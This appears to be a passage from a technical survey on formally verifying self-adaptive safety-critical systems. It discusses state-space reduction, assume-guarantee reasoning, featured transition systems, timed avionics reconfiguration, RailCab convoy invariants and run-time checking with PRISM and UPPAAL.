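The 151 properties concern only the car's configurations, not its sensor readings. They can establish that the car switches to the steering-based estimate when the yaw-rate sensor fails, but not how far that estimate may be from the true yaw rate. Schüle lists support for systems with real numbers as future work, and a model needs these to describe speeds and forces. The car's yaw-rate correction was also simplified and handles only driving straight ahead.

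Time in these models consists of cycles. The stability check can also give a limit on how many cycles adaptation takes. If the deletion in step 2 removes every state within k rounds, no chain of adaptations can last more than k − 1 cycles once the inputs are steady. The small building takes three rounds, so the limit is two cycles. The real maximum is one, because in the twelve states deleted last, the occupancy detection contradicts its own sensors, which never happens in a run.

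To convert cycles into milliseconds, engineers need to know the longest time the processor can take for one cycle. Schüle also leaves this analysis to future work. The stability property applies only when the inputs stop changing. On a patchy, icy road, the estimated probability of wheel slip may keep rising and falling, and the controller could switch configurations each time without violating the property.

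Adler and colleagues describe a process in which one tool chain translates the adaptation model into Quartz for the model checker. Another translates the same model into Simulink, a modelling program widely used in industry, which generates the code that runs on the vehicle. The proof applies to that code only if both translations are faithful. The group used a theorem prover to confirm that its simplifications of the model preserve the properties, but those proofs do not cover the code from Simulink.

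Translation can easily introduce small errors. The influence rule for motion detection requires a reaction point above 1 for full quality, but Schneider and colleagues' printed Quartz translation tests whether it is above 0. A detector with a reaction point of 1 would wrongly count as full occupancy detection. This may only be a misprint in an illustration, but a model checker given this program would verify the wrong rule without revealing the error.

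## Keeping the search feasible as modules multiply

The stability check took almost half an hour for the car's 28 modules, and a production stability program is far larger, with more than 10⁷² possible configurations. Engineers therefore shrink a model before they search it. Whichever method they use, they must show that anything a tool proves about the smaller model is also true of the original.

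### Splitting numbers into ranges

Many guards use a number only to compare it with a threshold. Adler and colleagues give the example of an integer input and the condition input ≥ 50. They use data abstraction to replace the integers with two values, low for anything under 50 and high for the rest, so the condition becomes input = high. The guard is still true for the same inputs, but the variable now has two possible values instead of infinitely many.

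A proof about the small abstract model also holds for the original system if the model can simulate everything the original does. Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter require each initial state of the original to correspond to an initial state of the model, and each transition to a transition of the model. Every run of the original then has an abstract counterpart, so if no abstract run breaks a rule, no real run does either.

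Their own model splits a sensor's confidence into low (up to 50), medium (51 to 100) and high (above 100). They first say the second sensor's confidence never falls below 50, which permits exactly 50, but 50 counts as low in the model. A sensor that stayed at 50 would violate the property they want to prove. The proof instead assumes that the confidence is always above 50.

Arithmetic causes more trouble than comparisons. Suppose a counter starts at 0, rises by one each cycle and returns to 0 after 10, so it never gets near 50. The model with only low and high must allow adding one to a low value to give either low or high, because 49 + 1 = 50. A tool checking whether the counter can reach 50 will therefore report a run that the real counter can't follow. A separate range for 0 to 10 would remove this false alarm, but someone has to notice that the model needs it.

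The extra runs can also make a false claim look true. Suppose a module is off and comes back on only when the same counter reaches 50. The real module stays off forever, but in the abstract model the counter can become high, so the module can come back on and the liveness formula is true.

This matters for the checks on the car, because the correctness criterion that Adler and colleagues use covers only claims about all paths. Of the four generic formulas that the model checker tested on the car, safety is such a claim, while liveness, reachability and persistence are claims that some path exists. A proof of these three carries over to the original model only if the reduction is exact, meaning that every behavior of the small model is also possible in the original. The split at 50 is exact for an input that can take any value in any cycle, provided that the model only compares it with 50,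 but it isn't exact for the counter.

### Deleting what cannot affect the property

An engineer can also delete variables that do not affect the property being checked. A tool starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable that helps determine them, and repeats this for the added variables until there are none left to add. The resulting set is the property's cone of influence, and the tool can delete every variable outside it.

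In the small building, the owner's rule is that the alarm must never run in full without a working camera. The alarm depends on occupancy detection, which depends on the camera and the motion detector. Neither the rule nor anything it depends on uses the lights or the dimmer, so the search can leave both out. This reduces the 18 nominal combinations to six and the four faulty ones to two, since it no longer matters whether the lights were in dim or switch.

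The remaining variables never read a deleted one, so they behave exactly as before. The reduction therefore preserves claims about both what can happen and what always happens, as long as the deleted part could never have halted the whole system. Leaving out the data to study adaptation alone works for the same reason.

How much a tool can delete depends on how the modules are connected. The rule that the alarm is never full while the lights are off involves all three modules, so the tool has to keep all three. Feedback also enlarges the cone. In the altered building, where the alarm takes over the camera, the alarm influences occupancy detection and hence the lights, so checking a property of the lights alone now requires keeping the alarm. If one sensor fault does affect most of a system's services, many of its cones will be large.

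### Having a theorem prover check each reduction

A bug in the software that carries out these reductions could invalidate every later proof. In *Translation Validation of System Abstractions*, Blech, Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter explain that one can guard against this by either verifying the program once or checking its result each time it runs. They chose to check each result, an approach they took from work on compilers.

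Their tool receives a system and a property. It produces a smaller system, a translated property and a proof script, which is a list of instructions for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. The script has to establish a relation R between the states of the two systems. For the split at 50, R says that the original value i is below 50 exactly when the abstract value is low. In their slides, Blech and colleagues reduce the task to two statements, written here with ŝ for a state of the small system:

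R(s₀, ŝ₀)

R(s, ŝ) ⇒ R(next(s), next(ŝ))

The two systems start in related states, and related states lead to related states, so by induction their states stay related however long they run. If a bug made the tool split the values at 60 while the original guard still compared them with 50, an input of 55 would switch the real module but not the abstract one. Their next states would no longer match, and Isabelle would reject the script.

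Checking each run lets engineers treat the reduction program as a black box and often replace it without changing the part that writes the proofs. A proof about one particular system is also usually easier than a proof about all possible systems. However, every run needs a new proof, which Isabelle must be able to check in a reasonable time. Blech and colleagues had applied the method successfully to data abstraction in adaptive automotive systems and left combining it with modular reasoning for future work.

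Isabelle can also prove properties of the full model directly. Such a proof can avoid the state explosion by using induction instead of visiting states, but Adler and colleagues warn that theorem proving can be rather tedious. They therefore use Isabelle mainly to justify reductions and leave the search to a model checker.

### Hiding configurations inside larger components

A group of modules may have many internal combinations that make no difference to the rest of the system. Adler, Schaefer and colleagues (2010), in *Component-based modeling and verification of dynamic adaptation in safety-critical embedded systems*, combine such a group into a hierarchical component with a small number of configurations. Engineers who use the component in a larger design consider only these configurations and can group such components again at the next level.

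Grouping modules can reduce the number of combinations to consider. Twenty-eight modules with three configurations each have 3²⁸ combinations, or about 23 trillion. If engineers divide them into seven groups of four, each group has 81 internal combinations. If only three configurations of each group are visible from outside, the groups can be combined in 3⁷ = 2,187 ways. The engineers would then have 7 × 81 + 2,187 = 2,754 combinations to consider, although each combination would still represent many states.

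The building already contains a small example of such hiding. A motion detector with a reaction point above 1 counts as full occupancy detection, so light control can use it like a camera. This is safe only if the detector is good enough for everything light control uses its signal for. More generally, each internal combination must meet the guarantees of the external configuration that represents it.

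Transient combinations make this harder. Suppose an engineer groups occupancy detection and the alarm into a security component that reports its configuration as full, reduced or off. For one cycle after the camera fails, the alarm is still in its full configuration while occupancy detection uses motion. If the component reports full during that cycle, the building's other components will act as if the camera worked, and a check that covers only the three external configurations will miss the fault. The component needs either another external configuration for this case or a stated delay.

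Grouping can also discard information that other modules could have used. If a component uses the same label, "degraded", for both motion detection and transponder detection, light control has to allow for the worse of the two and may leave the lights on longer than necessary. The system is still safe but performs worse.

### Proving modules separately

To check one group of modules on its own, an engineer has to assume something about the signals it receives from the other modules. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer states this assumption explicitly and then proves that the modules sending those signals satisfy it. If module 1's signals always satisfy assumption A, and module 2 satisfies property P whenever its inputs satisfy A, then the two together satisfy P.

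Schaefer and Poetzsch-Heffter use this idea on their sensor system. Module 1 chooses between sensors 1 and 2 and passes on the confidence of its choice, c₁₂. Module 2 combines this signal with sensor 3 and reports the lower of the two confidences, min(c₁₂, c₃). The output must never be low for three cycles in a row. The proof has three steps:

1. By assumption, c₃ is never low, so the minimum is low only when c₁₂ is low.
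2. Module 2 therefore meets the requirement if c₁₂ is never low for three cycles in a row.
3. A model checker can confirm this for module 1 alone. After two low cycles, a third makes the module switch to sensor 2, whose confidence is by assumption never low.

The tool never has to build the combined system. In this example, though, a person had to look at the definition of module 2 to find the right property to split off. The method helps less if two modules interact so closely that the assumption needed for one is nearly a full description of the other.

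In this example the reasoning runs in one direction, from module 1 to module 2. It becomes treacherous when each module relies on the other. Take the two car components that calculate yaw rate and speed, and suppose that the wheel-speed signals have failed, so each component depends on the other's output. Each marks its own output as valid exactly when the other's output was valid one cycle earlier. Two claims are then true:

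- If the speed is always valid, the yaw rate is valid in every cycle after the first.
- If the yaw rate is always valid, the speed is valid in every cycle after the first.

If both outputs start out invalid, they stay invalid forever, and both claims are still true because neither condition is ever met. The claims therefore don't imply that both outputs are always valid.

A sound argument needs a base case and has to move forward in time. If both outputs are valid in cycle 0, and the validity of each in cycle n guarantees the validity of the other in cycle n + 1, then both are valid in every cycle by induction. The one-cycle delay between modules makes this induction possible. It doesn't work for guarantees that something will happen eventually. If each component guaranteed only that it would recover at some point after the other had recovered, both guarantees could hold even if neither component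 ever recovered.

Even the sound argument is only about the labels that describe data quality. If two components had valid outputs when the wheel signals failed, they would keep marking each other's data as valid indefinitely, although no measurement supported either estimate. Better logic wouldn't solve this, because the rule that sets the quality labels is wrong.

### Checking a family of variants in one run

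Manufacturers often sell one system in many versions. A carmaker might offer the same controller with and without certain sensors, and would want a proof for every version. Examining them one at a time takes a lot of work. *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019) cites a project that tested all 26,256 variants of JHipster, a web application generator. The tests took eight person-months to set up and 4,376 hours of computing to run. The Linux kernel has more than ten thousand options, and *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (2026) still treats sampling as unavoidable when testing systems of this kind.

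A featured transition system describes a family of system variants in one model. Each transition has a condition on features, the optional parts that distinguish the variants, and a variant can take the transition only if its features satisfy the condition. In Cordy and colleagues' example, a family of 12 vending machines, the payment transition has the condition "not free drinks". Deleting the transitions whose conditions a machine doesn't meet leaves the ordinary model of that machine.

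The search records which variants can reach each state. It starts with all 12 machines together. Those with free drinks go straight to drink selection, while the others first take payment and give change. When the search reaches the selection state a second time, it continues only for machines it hasn't seen there. It therefore explores the selection state twice instead of 12 times. When the search finds a fault, it reports exactly which variants have it.

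This works because variants share behaviour. In the worst case, every variant behaves differently from the start, so the method has to examine each one separately and also do the extra work of handling feature conditions.

Classen, Heymans and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Software Product Lines*, combined the idea with decision diagrams. They added one yes/no variable per feature, which never changes during a run, and let the initial states include every permitted combination. An ordinary symbolic search then covers all variants at once. They tried it on an elevator with nine optional features, and thus 512 variants, and checked 15 properties. For a building with six floors, the times were:

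| Property | 512 separate checks | One combined check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest speed-up | 30.67 s | 0.04 s | 767 |
| Median speed-up | 67.76 s | 18.44 s | 3.7 |
| Smallest speed-up | 105.07 s | 322.53 s | 0.33 |
| All 15 together | 1,003 s | 612 s | 1.6 |

The combined check was faster for 14 of the 15 properties, and more than a hundred times faster for four of them. But the remaining property took more than half of the total time, so an engineer checking all 15 would have saved only about 40% of the time. Some of the largest speedups are probably partly due to startup time. The quickest separate checks averaged 0.06 seconds for each of the 512 variants, and much of that may have gone into starting the tool and loading the model.

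The comparison between the two methods wasn't quite even. Classen and colleagues computed a good variable order for the combined model beforehand, whereas the tool had to reorder variables while checking the separate models. However, the times for the separate models exclude the work of generating all 512 of them. As the number of floors grew, the high speed-ups tended to rise and the low ones to fall, so speed-ups on small models don't reliably predict those on large ones.

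### Families that change while they run

In an ordinary featured transition system, each variant keeps its features for the whole run. The measured speed-ups therefore apply to verifying many fixed versions of a product, and don't show how much faster a tool could check a car that switches configurations while driving. *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems* (Cordy, Classen and colleagues, 2013) extended the model to features that change during a run. Some of these features belong to the system and others to its environment, where a feature might be a broken part or an attacker's new ability. A full state in the extended model consists of the system's ordinary state, its current features and the environment's current features.

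Their example is a program that forwards messages over a network that may or may not be safe. The program can switch encryption on and off, but not between routing a message and becoming ready for the next one. It must not send unencrypted messages while the network is unsafe. If it waits until after routing to check whether the network is safe, it may be too late to switch encryption on. It can always meet the requirement by turning encryption on as soon as a message arrives.

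To find this out, the tool has to treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. In Cordy and colleagues' logic, A means that the system can choose its reconfigurations so that the property holds whatever the environment does, instead of the usual "on all paths". They call a system resilient if it can meet all its requirements in this sense from at least one initial configuration. A positive answer means that suitable switching rules exist, but the engineers still have to put them into the product. In the car example, the model checker tested rules that the engineers had already fixed.

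A game is harder to solve than a search. With S the set of ordinary states, Fₑ the environment's features and Fₛ the system's, the paper's bound on the running time is proportional to

|S|² × 2^(2|Fₑ|) × 2^|Fₛ|.

Each additional kind of failure in the environment quadruples the bound, and each system feature added doubles it. The paper gives no measured times. It also assumes the system can observe everything about its surroundings, which Cordy and colleagues concede is unrealistic for most systems. With partial observation, the problem becomes far more complex and often undecidable.

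More recent work computes the switching rules instead of only checking them. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (2025) generates policies for placing and copying computations across a distributed system, and guarantees in advance that the policies satisfy the resilience requirements.

Cordy and colleagues' model also treats every reconfiguration as instantaneous. They point out that enabling encryption might in practice require downloading code first, and the program would then have to hold the message until the download finished.

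## Reconfigurations that take time or create new components

Most real reconfigurations take time. Cordy and colleagues mention the example of downloading encryption code. A component may have to finish its current work, hand data to its replacement or start a new program. Meanwhile the system is in neither its old configuration nor its new one, so engineers have to state what must hold before, during and after the change.

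### Handing over from one program to the next

Zhang and Cheng (2006), in *Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics*, treat an adaptive system as several ordinary programs joined by changes. They add an "adapt" operator to LTL, the logic used above for stability:

φ —Ω→ ψ

Here φ describes the old program, ψ the new one, and Ω the moment of change. A run satisfies the formula if it splits into two parts such that the first satisfies φ, the second satisfies ψ, and the two states on either side of the split satisfy Ω. The operator makes such claims easier to write, but every formula in the extended logic has an equivalent in plain LTL.

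Suppose a sender and a receiver switch to a new encryption method. The old program still has an obligation, because the receiver must decode every packet that the sender encrypted with the old method. Zhang and Cheng distinguish three ways to make the change:

| Kind of change | What happens after the request | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | The old program runs as usual until it has no unfinished obligations, and the new one then takes over | The old program is sure to reach such a point by itself |
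| Guided | The old program runs under a restriction, such as sending no new packets, until its obligations are complete | It might otherwise stay busy indefinitely |
| Overlap | The new program starts before the old one stops, and a restriction applies while both run | The service must not pause |

With S for the old program's specification, T for the new one's and R for the restriction, the one-point and guided changes become

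(S ∧ F request) —Ω→ T

(S ∧ (F request —Ω₁→ R)) —Ω₂→ T

In the guided version, R starts to apply after the request, while S still holds. An overlap needs a longer formula because T begins before S ends.

Some guarantees hold under all three kinds of change. If S and T both ensure that a certain condition never occurs, it never occurs in a run that passes from one program to the other. The same is true of guarantees that whenever one thing happens, another eventually follows. But it isn't true of every temporal property. For example, if each program sends an encryption key at most once per run, a run that passes through both could do so twice.

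The result also depends on the system meeting its specification during the change, which the small building doesn't do. Suppose S describes the building with a camera, T describes it with motion detection only, and both include the owner's rule about the full alarm. Wherever the run is split in two, one part contains the single cycle in which the alarm runs in full without a camera, and that part breaks the rule.

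In the underlying model of adaptive programs, the intermediate states of a change cannot form a cycle, so the system can't loop among them forever. The system also can't return from these states to the old program, so engineers have to handle separately any change that is abandoned halfway. *Model checking of adaptive programs with mode-extended linear temporal logic* describes a later logic whose formulas can refer directly to the system's current mode, and translates these formulas for the existing model checker NuSMV.

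### A time limit and an invariant for the change itself

The formulas above require a change to happen eventually, but an aircraft can't wait indefinitely. Strunk and Knight (2004) set out a stricter framework in *Assured Reconfiguration of Embedded Real-Time Software*, with an example from NASA's Runway Incursion Prevention System. Strunk, Knight and Aiello (2005) extended the framework from single processes to software that runs concurrently.

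A reconfiguration in this framework begins when an application signals a problem. It ends when all applications have finished initialising, or when another signal starts a new reconfiguration. Knight (2005), in *Assured Reconfiguration*, lists what engineers must prove:

1. The new configuration is appropriate for the circumstances.
2. Every reconfiguration finishes within its time limit.
3. The system invariant holds throughout the reconfiguration.

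The sequence of signals is also restricted. Otherwise, a rapid series of faults could presumably keep interrupting one reconfiguration with the next, so that the system never settled.

Knight's example is an unmanned aircraft with four applications: sensors, flight control, autopilot and pilot interface. It can reconfigure after problems with its electrical power, rudder or autopilot. If the rudder jams fully to the left, the change takes four frames, which are fixed periods of computing time:

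| Frame | Action | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sensor application signals the fault, and the others run normally | Every application's invariant |
| 2 | The applications prepare for a possible reconfiguration | Every application's postcondition |
| 3 | Flight control prepares to compensate for the rudder, and the others run normally | Flight control's transition condition and the others' invariants |
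| 4 | All applications run normally | Every application's invariant |

Flight control may therefore temporarily stop satisfying its own invariant, but it must meet other stated conditions in the meantime, and the invariant of the whole system always holds.

Knight and Strunk used the theorem prover PVS to prove the general properties once for every system that fits the framework. Checking one of these proofs took 13,048 seconds, more than three and a half hours. An engineer with a new system only has to show that its description meets the framework's conditions. For the unmanned aircraft, PVS generated 75 conditions, and the group proved them all. Most came from the way the group used PVS, and most of the others were trivial. Knight warns that larger systems could need harder proofs.

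The framework relies on fail-stop components, which stop when they fail instead of producing wrong results. A fail-stop computer also preserves part of its storage, so another computer can continue its work. The faulty unit on Qantas flight 72 didn't stop, so a proof that assumed fail-stop behaviour wouldn't have covered it.

### Checking deadlines before the aircraft flies

A configuration can have all the right components and still be too slow. This problem concerns da Fontoura, do Nascimento and colleagues (2019), in *Timing Assurance of Avionic Reconfiguration Schemes using Formal Analysis*, who study aircraft computers that take over each other's software after a failure. Their method works out the possible placements of the software in advance:

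1. Start from a placement that meets every deadline, and suppose that one of the computers fails.
2. Move its software to the remaining computers, dropping less critical programs if necessary.
3. Model each program as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. The automaton enters an error state if the program misses its deadline.
4. Use the model checker UPPAAL to prove that no program can reach its error state. If the proof succeeds, add the placement to the diagram of permitted states. If it doesn't, mark this failure as one the system cannot survive.
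5. Repeat the procedure for every failure in every new placement.

The aircraft carries the finished diagram and looks up the right placement in it when a computer fails. Each computer already stores all the programs it might have to run, so a failure doesn't overload the communication network with copies of software. Before changing its schedule, a computer checks with the monitor on the supposedly failed machine, and it keeps its old schedule unless the monitor confirms the fault. This prevents a faulty central manager from forcing a change by itself.

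UPPAAL checks the deadlines within each placement but not the gap between two placements, when the failed computer's functions are missing. Da Fontoura and colleagues instead require engineers to design the applications to tolerate the longest possible gap.

The case study has 22 software items, including flight control, fuel monitoring and a map server. The time each item needs is synthetic but consistent with real projects. Some flight control items come in pairs that must run on different types of computer, and software of different criticality can't share a partition (a protected slot of computing time). UPPAAL took 13,503 seconds (3.75 hours) to check the initial placement alone and explored more than 62 million states, even with an over-approximation that reduces the number of states.

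The number of further placements grows quickly with the number of computers because the diagram distinguishes the order in which computers fail. Four computers can fail in 64 different sequences of one or more failures, and six can fail in 1,956. If every placement took as long to check as the first, checking all 1,956 would take about ten months on one machine. The real total would be lower because many sequences soon reach a failure that the system can't survive. Da Fontoura and colleagues acknowledge that larger applications will need heuristics to reduce the number of orders.

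The order of failures matters even in their small introductory example. The system survives losing computer 1 and then computer 2, but not the reverse, although the same computers remain in both cases. The remaining hardware is evidently sufficient, so the problem is how the algorithm places the software. An alternative is to look for a good placement for each set of surviving computers, which would reduce the 1,956 cases to 63. However, the system might then have to move more software after each failure.

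The method also assumes that computers fail one at a time. The diagram has no entry for a power fault that stops two of them at once.

### Processors that create and remove tasks

The avionics method moves a fixed list of programs, but other systems start new processes and end old ones as they run. *Hybrid Automata Theoretic Specification and Verification of CPU-DRP Reconfigurable Systems* (Yanase, Minami and colleagues, 2012) models a system in which an ordinary CPU passes parts of its work, called "co-tasks", to a dynamically reconfigurable processor, a chip that rearranges its circuits during operation. The chip has eight tiles of circuitry and can run several co-tasks at once if there is room, but all of them run at the speed of the slowest.

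Timed automata can't easily describe this because their clocks always advance at the same rate. A linear hybrid automaton has variables that can change at a different constant rate in each state. If a half-speed co-task joins a full-speed one, the variable that measures the full-speed one's progress starts to grow half as fast.

Yanase and colleagues checked six properties of a system with two tasks and two co-tasks. Each check took less than 15 seconds and 600 MB of memory. The slowest was whether the CPU tasks always meet their deadlines. The schedule is tight. Task A runs every 70 milliseconds and needs the CPU for 30 of them. Task B has lower priority and needs 97 milliseconds of CPU time within 200. In the first 200 milliseconds, A uses 90 and the CPU is idle for 10 while both tasks wait for the chip, which leaves B 100, three more than it needs. The tool also found a failing case in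 which B still needed 30 milliseconds of CPU time with only 29 left before its deadline. This would happen under the same schedule if B needed 110 milliseconds in total.

In this model, every co-task that might exist has its own automaton from the start, which stays idle until the system needs it. Yanase and colleagues warn that this can cause a state explosion. The group therefore developed dynamic linear hybrid automata, in which a transition can create or destroy another automaton, so the model contains only the processes that currently exist. They later used this language to model a CPU and a reconfigurable processor and verified several properties with a reachability search. Such a search still has to visit the configurations that arise, and it may never end if a system can keep creating components without limit.

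### Convoys of any length

RailCab is a German research project on small autonomous rail shuttles, which save energy by driving close together in convoys without touching. Shuttles join and leave convoys as they travel, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be or what the track network will look like.

*Symbolic Invariant Verification for Systems with Dynamic Structural Adaptation* (Becker, Beyer and colleagues, 2006) describes such a system as a graph. Shuttles and sections of track are nodes, and edges record facts such as "shuttle 1 is on track 4" or "track 5 follows track 4". A graph transformation rule replaces one pattern with another, so it can add or delete nodes as well as edges. A forbidden pattern describes an accident, such as two shuttles on a section of track that has room for only one.

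The group first tried to enumerate the reachable graphs with the model checker GROOVE. On a network with only 15 sections of track, the search took 2 minutes with three shuttles, 7 with four and 55 with five, and was intractable with more. The result of a completed search would also be valid only for that network and starting position. A railway of unlimited size has infinitely many reachable graphs.

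An inductive invariant makes the list unnecessary. A property I is inductive if no rule can lead from a graph that satisfies it to one that doesn't. For every graph G and every graph G′ that a rule can produce from G,

G satisfies I ⇒ G′ satisfies I.

If the starting graph also satisfies I, then every reachable graph does, by induction on the number of steps. In the small building, "the alarm is never full while the lights are off" is inductive, so one can prove it without searching the reachable combinations.

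There are infinitely many railway graphs, but a rule changes only a few nodes and edges. If it creates a forbidden pattern, that pattern must overlap with the part of the graph the rule changed. The tool lists the finitely many possible overlaps and applies the rule backwards to each. The rule is harmless if, for each of these "before" graphs, either the graph already contained a forbidden pattern or a rule with higher priority would have applied instead.

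### Working through a convoy rule

A simplified shuttle model, with a single line and no junctions, needs five rules. A shuttle that has set off still counts as being on its old section until it arrives.

- **Link:** If the next section is occupied, create a coordination object that makes the approaching shuttle the rear and the other the front of a pair. This rule takes priority over the others, and a further rule deletes the object once the front shuttle has moved away.
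- **Depart:** A shuttle that isn't the rear of a pair may set off for the next section.
- **Follow:** The rear shuttle may set off for the front shuttle's section if the front shuttle has itself set off.
- **Arrive:** A shuttle that has set off for an empty section moves onto it.
- **Crash:** A shuttle that has set off for a section where another shuttle is standing still moves onto it anyway.

The crash rule describes physics, so the engineers can't simply delete it. They have to prove that it never gets a chance to apply.

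When the only forbidden pattern is two shuttles on one section, the crash rule fails the check. Applying the rule backwards from the collision gives a graph in which one shuttle has set off towards another that is standing still. This graph contains no forbidden pattern, because the two shuttles are on different sections.

In this situation, a shuttle has set off for a section where another is standing still. The other rules are meant to prevent this, so the engineer adds it as a second forbidden pattern. The crash rule now passes because its "before" graph is already forbidden, but the engineer must also show that no rule can create the new pattern.

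The follow rule passes the check. After it applies, the rear shuttle has set off for section 2, and the front shuttle is still on section 2 but has set off for section 3. The rule's only relevant change is the rear shuttle's departure, so a new forbidden pattern would have to consist of the rear shuttle and a shuttle standing still on section 2. The front shuttle isn't standing still. A third shuttle could be, but then section 2 already held two shuttles before the rule applied, which is forbidden.

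The depart rule could create the pattern only if the next section were occupied, and in that case the link rule would have applied first. The arrive rule leaves a shuttle standing on its new section, so it could create the pattern only if a second shuttle were already on its way there. On a single line, both shuttles must have come from the same section, so they had already collided before the rule applied. The link rule moves no shuttles, so it cannot create the pattern. Shuttles on this line therefore never collide, however many there are, as long as the starting position contains neither forbidden pattern.

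At a junction, the argument for the arrive rule fails because two shuttles can approach the same section from different tracks. Becker and colleagues have another rule that makes a shuttle give way where tracks join. Their complete model has eight rules and 19 forbidden patterns, 15 of which only enforce basic facts about the structure, such as that a shuttle can't be on two sections at once. Giese and Lambers (2015) report in *Invariant Checking for Graph Transformation* that the check took 34 minutes when the tool handled the overlaps one by one and 5 minutes with decision diagrams. This is less time than the search for five shuttles on 15 sections took, and the result covers every network and every number of shuttles.

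### Why a failed check may be a false alarm

The first check of the crash rule failed even though the five rules are safe. An inductive check considers every graph without a forbidden pattern, and these graphs over-approximate the reachable set. They included the graph with a shuttle heading for a stationary shuttle, which the system could never have produced from a safe start.

If a design error in the follow rule had let the rear shuttle set off too early, the check of the crash rule would have reported the same "before" graph. The engineer has to work out whether the system can reach that graph, then correct a rule if it can or forbid another pattern if it can't. A wrong guess can't produce a false proof, because the tool also checks each added pattern against every rule. If the system could create the pattern from a permitted start, one of those checks would fail. Assumptions about the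 outside world, such as the layout of the tracks, aren't checked this way.

Patterns that require something to be absent can cause a rarer kind of false alarm. The tool may then report a "before" pattern that looks safe, even though every complete graph that matches it also contains a forbidden pattern.

Looking back more than one step removes some false alarms automatically. Schneider, Maximova and Giese (2022), in *Invariant Analysis for Multi-Agent Graph Transformation Systems using k-Induction*, consider shuttles that must not drive fast through construction sites. A warning four sections before each site makes them slow down. One step before a violation, a fast shuttle is on the section just before the site, and that graph alone doesn't show that this is impossible. The analysis has to look back four steps to reach the warning, which would have slowed the shuttle down.

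The method, k-induction, builds paths of up to k steps backwards from a violation of the invariant. If a path reaches a permitted starting state, the invariant is false. If no path can be extended, it is true. If paths remain after k steps, the result is inconclusive. A larger k may settle the question, but no value works for every system, because graph transformation systems can simulate any computer program.

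When there are many shuttles, the backward steps may belong to different ones, and four steps by four distant shuttles don't help explain how the speeding shuttle got to the construction site. Schneider, Maximova and Giese therefore discard paths in which the newest step has no connection with what the path has already established. They prove that this doesn't make the verdicts wrong, and the method now terminates in some cases where it previously didn't.

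The 2006 convoy proof contains no clocks. Becker and colleagues instead assume that shuttles can always link up in time, because they have about ten times as long to set up a link as they have to react once linked. A later version adds clocks to the graphs. Giese and Lambers report that this version's example needed only four rules and two forbidden patterns, and that checks took 329 milliseconds on average.

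In *Verification and Simulation of Self-Adaptive Mechatronic Systems*, Heinzemann (2015) found that existing development methods could analyse either hard time limits or changes in software structure, but not both. His method for RailCab uses model checking for the software components and verifies their reconfigurations, including the timing. He uses simulation to test whether the components work properly with the controllers that regulate the shuttle's physical motion, so these tests cover only the situations engineers choose to simulate.

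## Checking changes at run time and approving them in advance

The methods described so far require engineers to know a system's rules before deployment. Even the convoy proof, which covers any number of shuttles, assumes a fixed set of rules. For some products, engineers can't know the rules in advance. *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems* (2021), by Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig of Siemens, describes a planned car platform that could take on new functions and components while the car is in use. The configurations such a car might have over its lifetime are unknown and potentially infinite, so a safety analysis can't start by listing them.

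Engineers can do some of the checking at run time, when it may be easier. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, point out that many variables that are open during development have definite values in the running system, so a tool has fewer states to search. A car design with thirty optional parts allows about a billion combinations, but a particular car has only one of them on a given day. However, a check may fail just when the system needs a new configuration, so the system must have something safe to do in the meantime.

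### Re-verifying a model with current measurements

ENTRUST, a method that Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) present in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, divides the proofs between design time and run time. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. It can choose among seven combinations of active sensors and 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second, which makes 147 configurations. It has four requirements:

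- It should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres.
- Its sensors should use at most 120 joules in every 10 metres.
- Among the configurations that satisfy both conditions, it should use the one with the lowest cost, which depends on energy and travel time.
- If it can't find such a configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it must stop.

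The engineers know all 147 configurations in advance, but not how well the sensors will work during the mission. So they model each sensor as a Markov chain, a set of states with rates or probabilities for moving between them, and leave the measurement rate unspecified.

In one scenario, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 drops from four measurements per second to one. The controller then does the following:

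1. It notices that the new rate differs from the stored one and enters it in the model.
2. It runs the probabilistic model checker PRISM, which calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the expected energy use for each configuration.
3. It discards the configurations that violate either limit and picks the cheapest of the rest.
4. It switches sensor 1 on, then switches sensor 3 off, and finally raises the speed to 3.2 metres per second.

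The vehicle's published rates show why it had to change. The table counts all measurements, accurate or not, and leaves out the energy needed to switch sensors on and off.

| | Before the fault | After the fault, unchanged | New configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sensors | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Speed | 2.8 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| Measurements per second | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Measurements in 10 metres | 28.6 | 17.9 | 28.1 |
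| Energy in 10 metres | 64 J | 42 J | 77 J |

Calinescu and colleagues calculate that after the fault, the old configuration would take only 13 accurate measurements, short of the target of 20. It would miss the target even if all its measurements were accurate.

The run-time check took less than 1.5 seconds of the two-second limit, or about 10 milliseconds per configuration. A fourth sensor would raise the number of configurations to 315, and at the same speed the check could take about three seconds. Calinescu and colleagues consider their tool suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In earlier work on a variant of the vehicle, some of these researchers stored recent results and checked likely future configurations in advance, which often cut the average checking time more than tenfold.

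Before deployment, the engineers use the model checker UPPAAL to prove that the controller always selects a speed of zero if the analysis takes longer than two seconds. The vehicle's safety therefore doesn't depend on PRISM finishing in time, although at top speed the vehicle may cover 10 metres before it begins to stop. The group's second system, which trades foreign currency, chooses among 64 combinations of outside services and places no orders if it can't find an acceptable combination within two seconds. Both systems can safely do nothing, unlike an aircraft in flight.

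The run-time result is also weaker than an invariant. PRISM calculates an average, so a configuration expected to produce exactly 20 accurate measurements will fall short on many stretches. This is more likely to matter because the controller favours configurations that use less energy and time. For any given set of sensors, going faster reduces both over 10 metres, so the best acceptable speed is the fastest one that still yields enough measurements. The controller therefore tends to choose configurations near the limit, where a small error in an estimated rate could make the result wrong.

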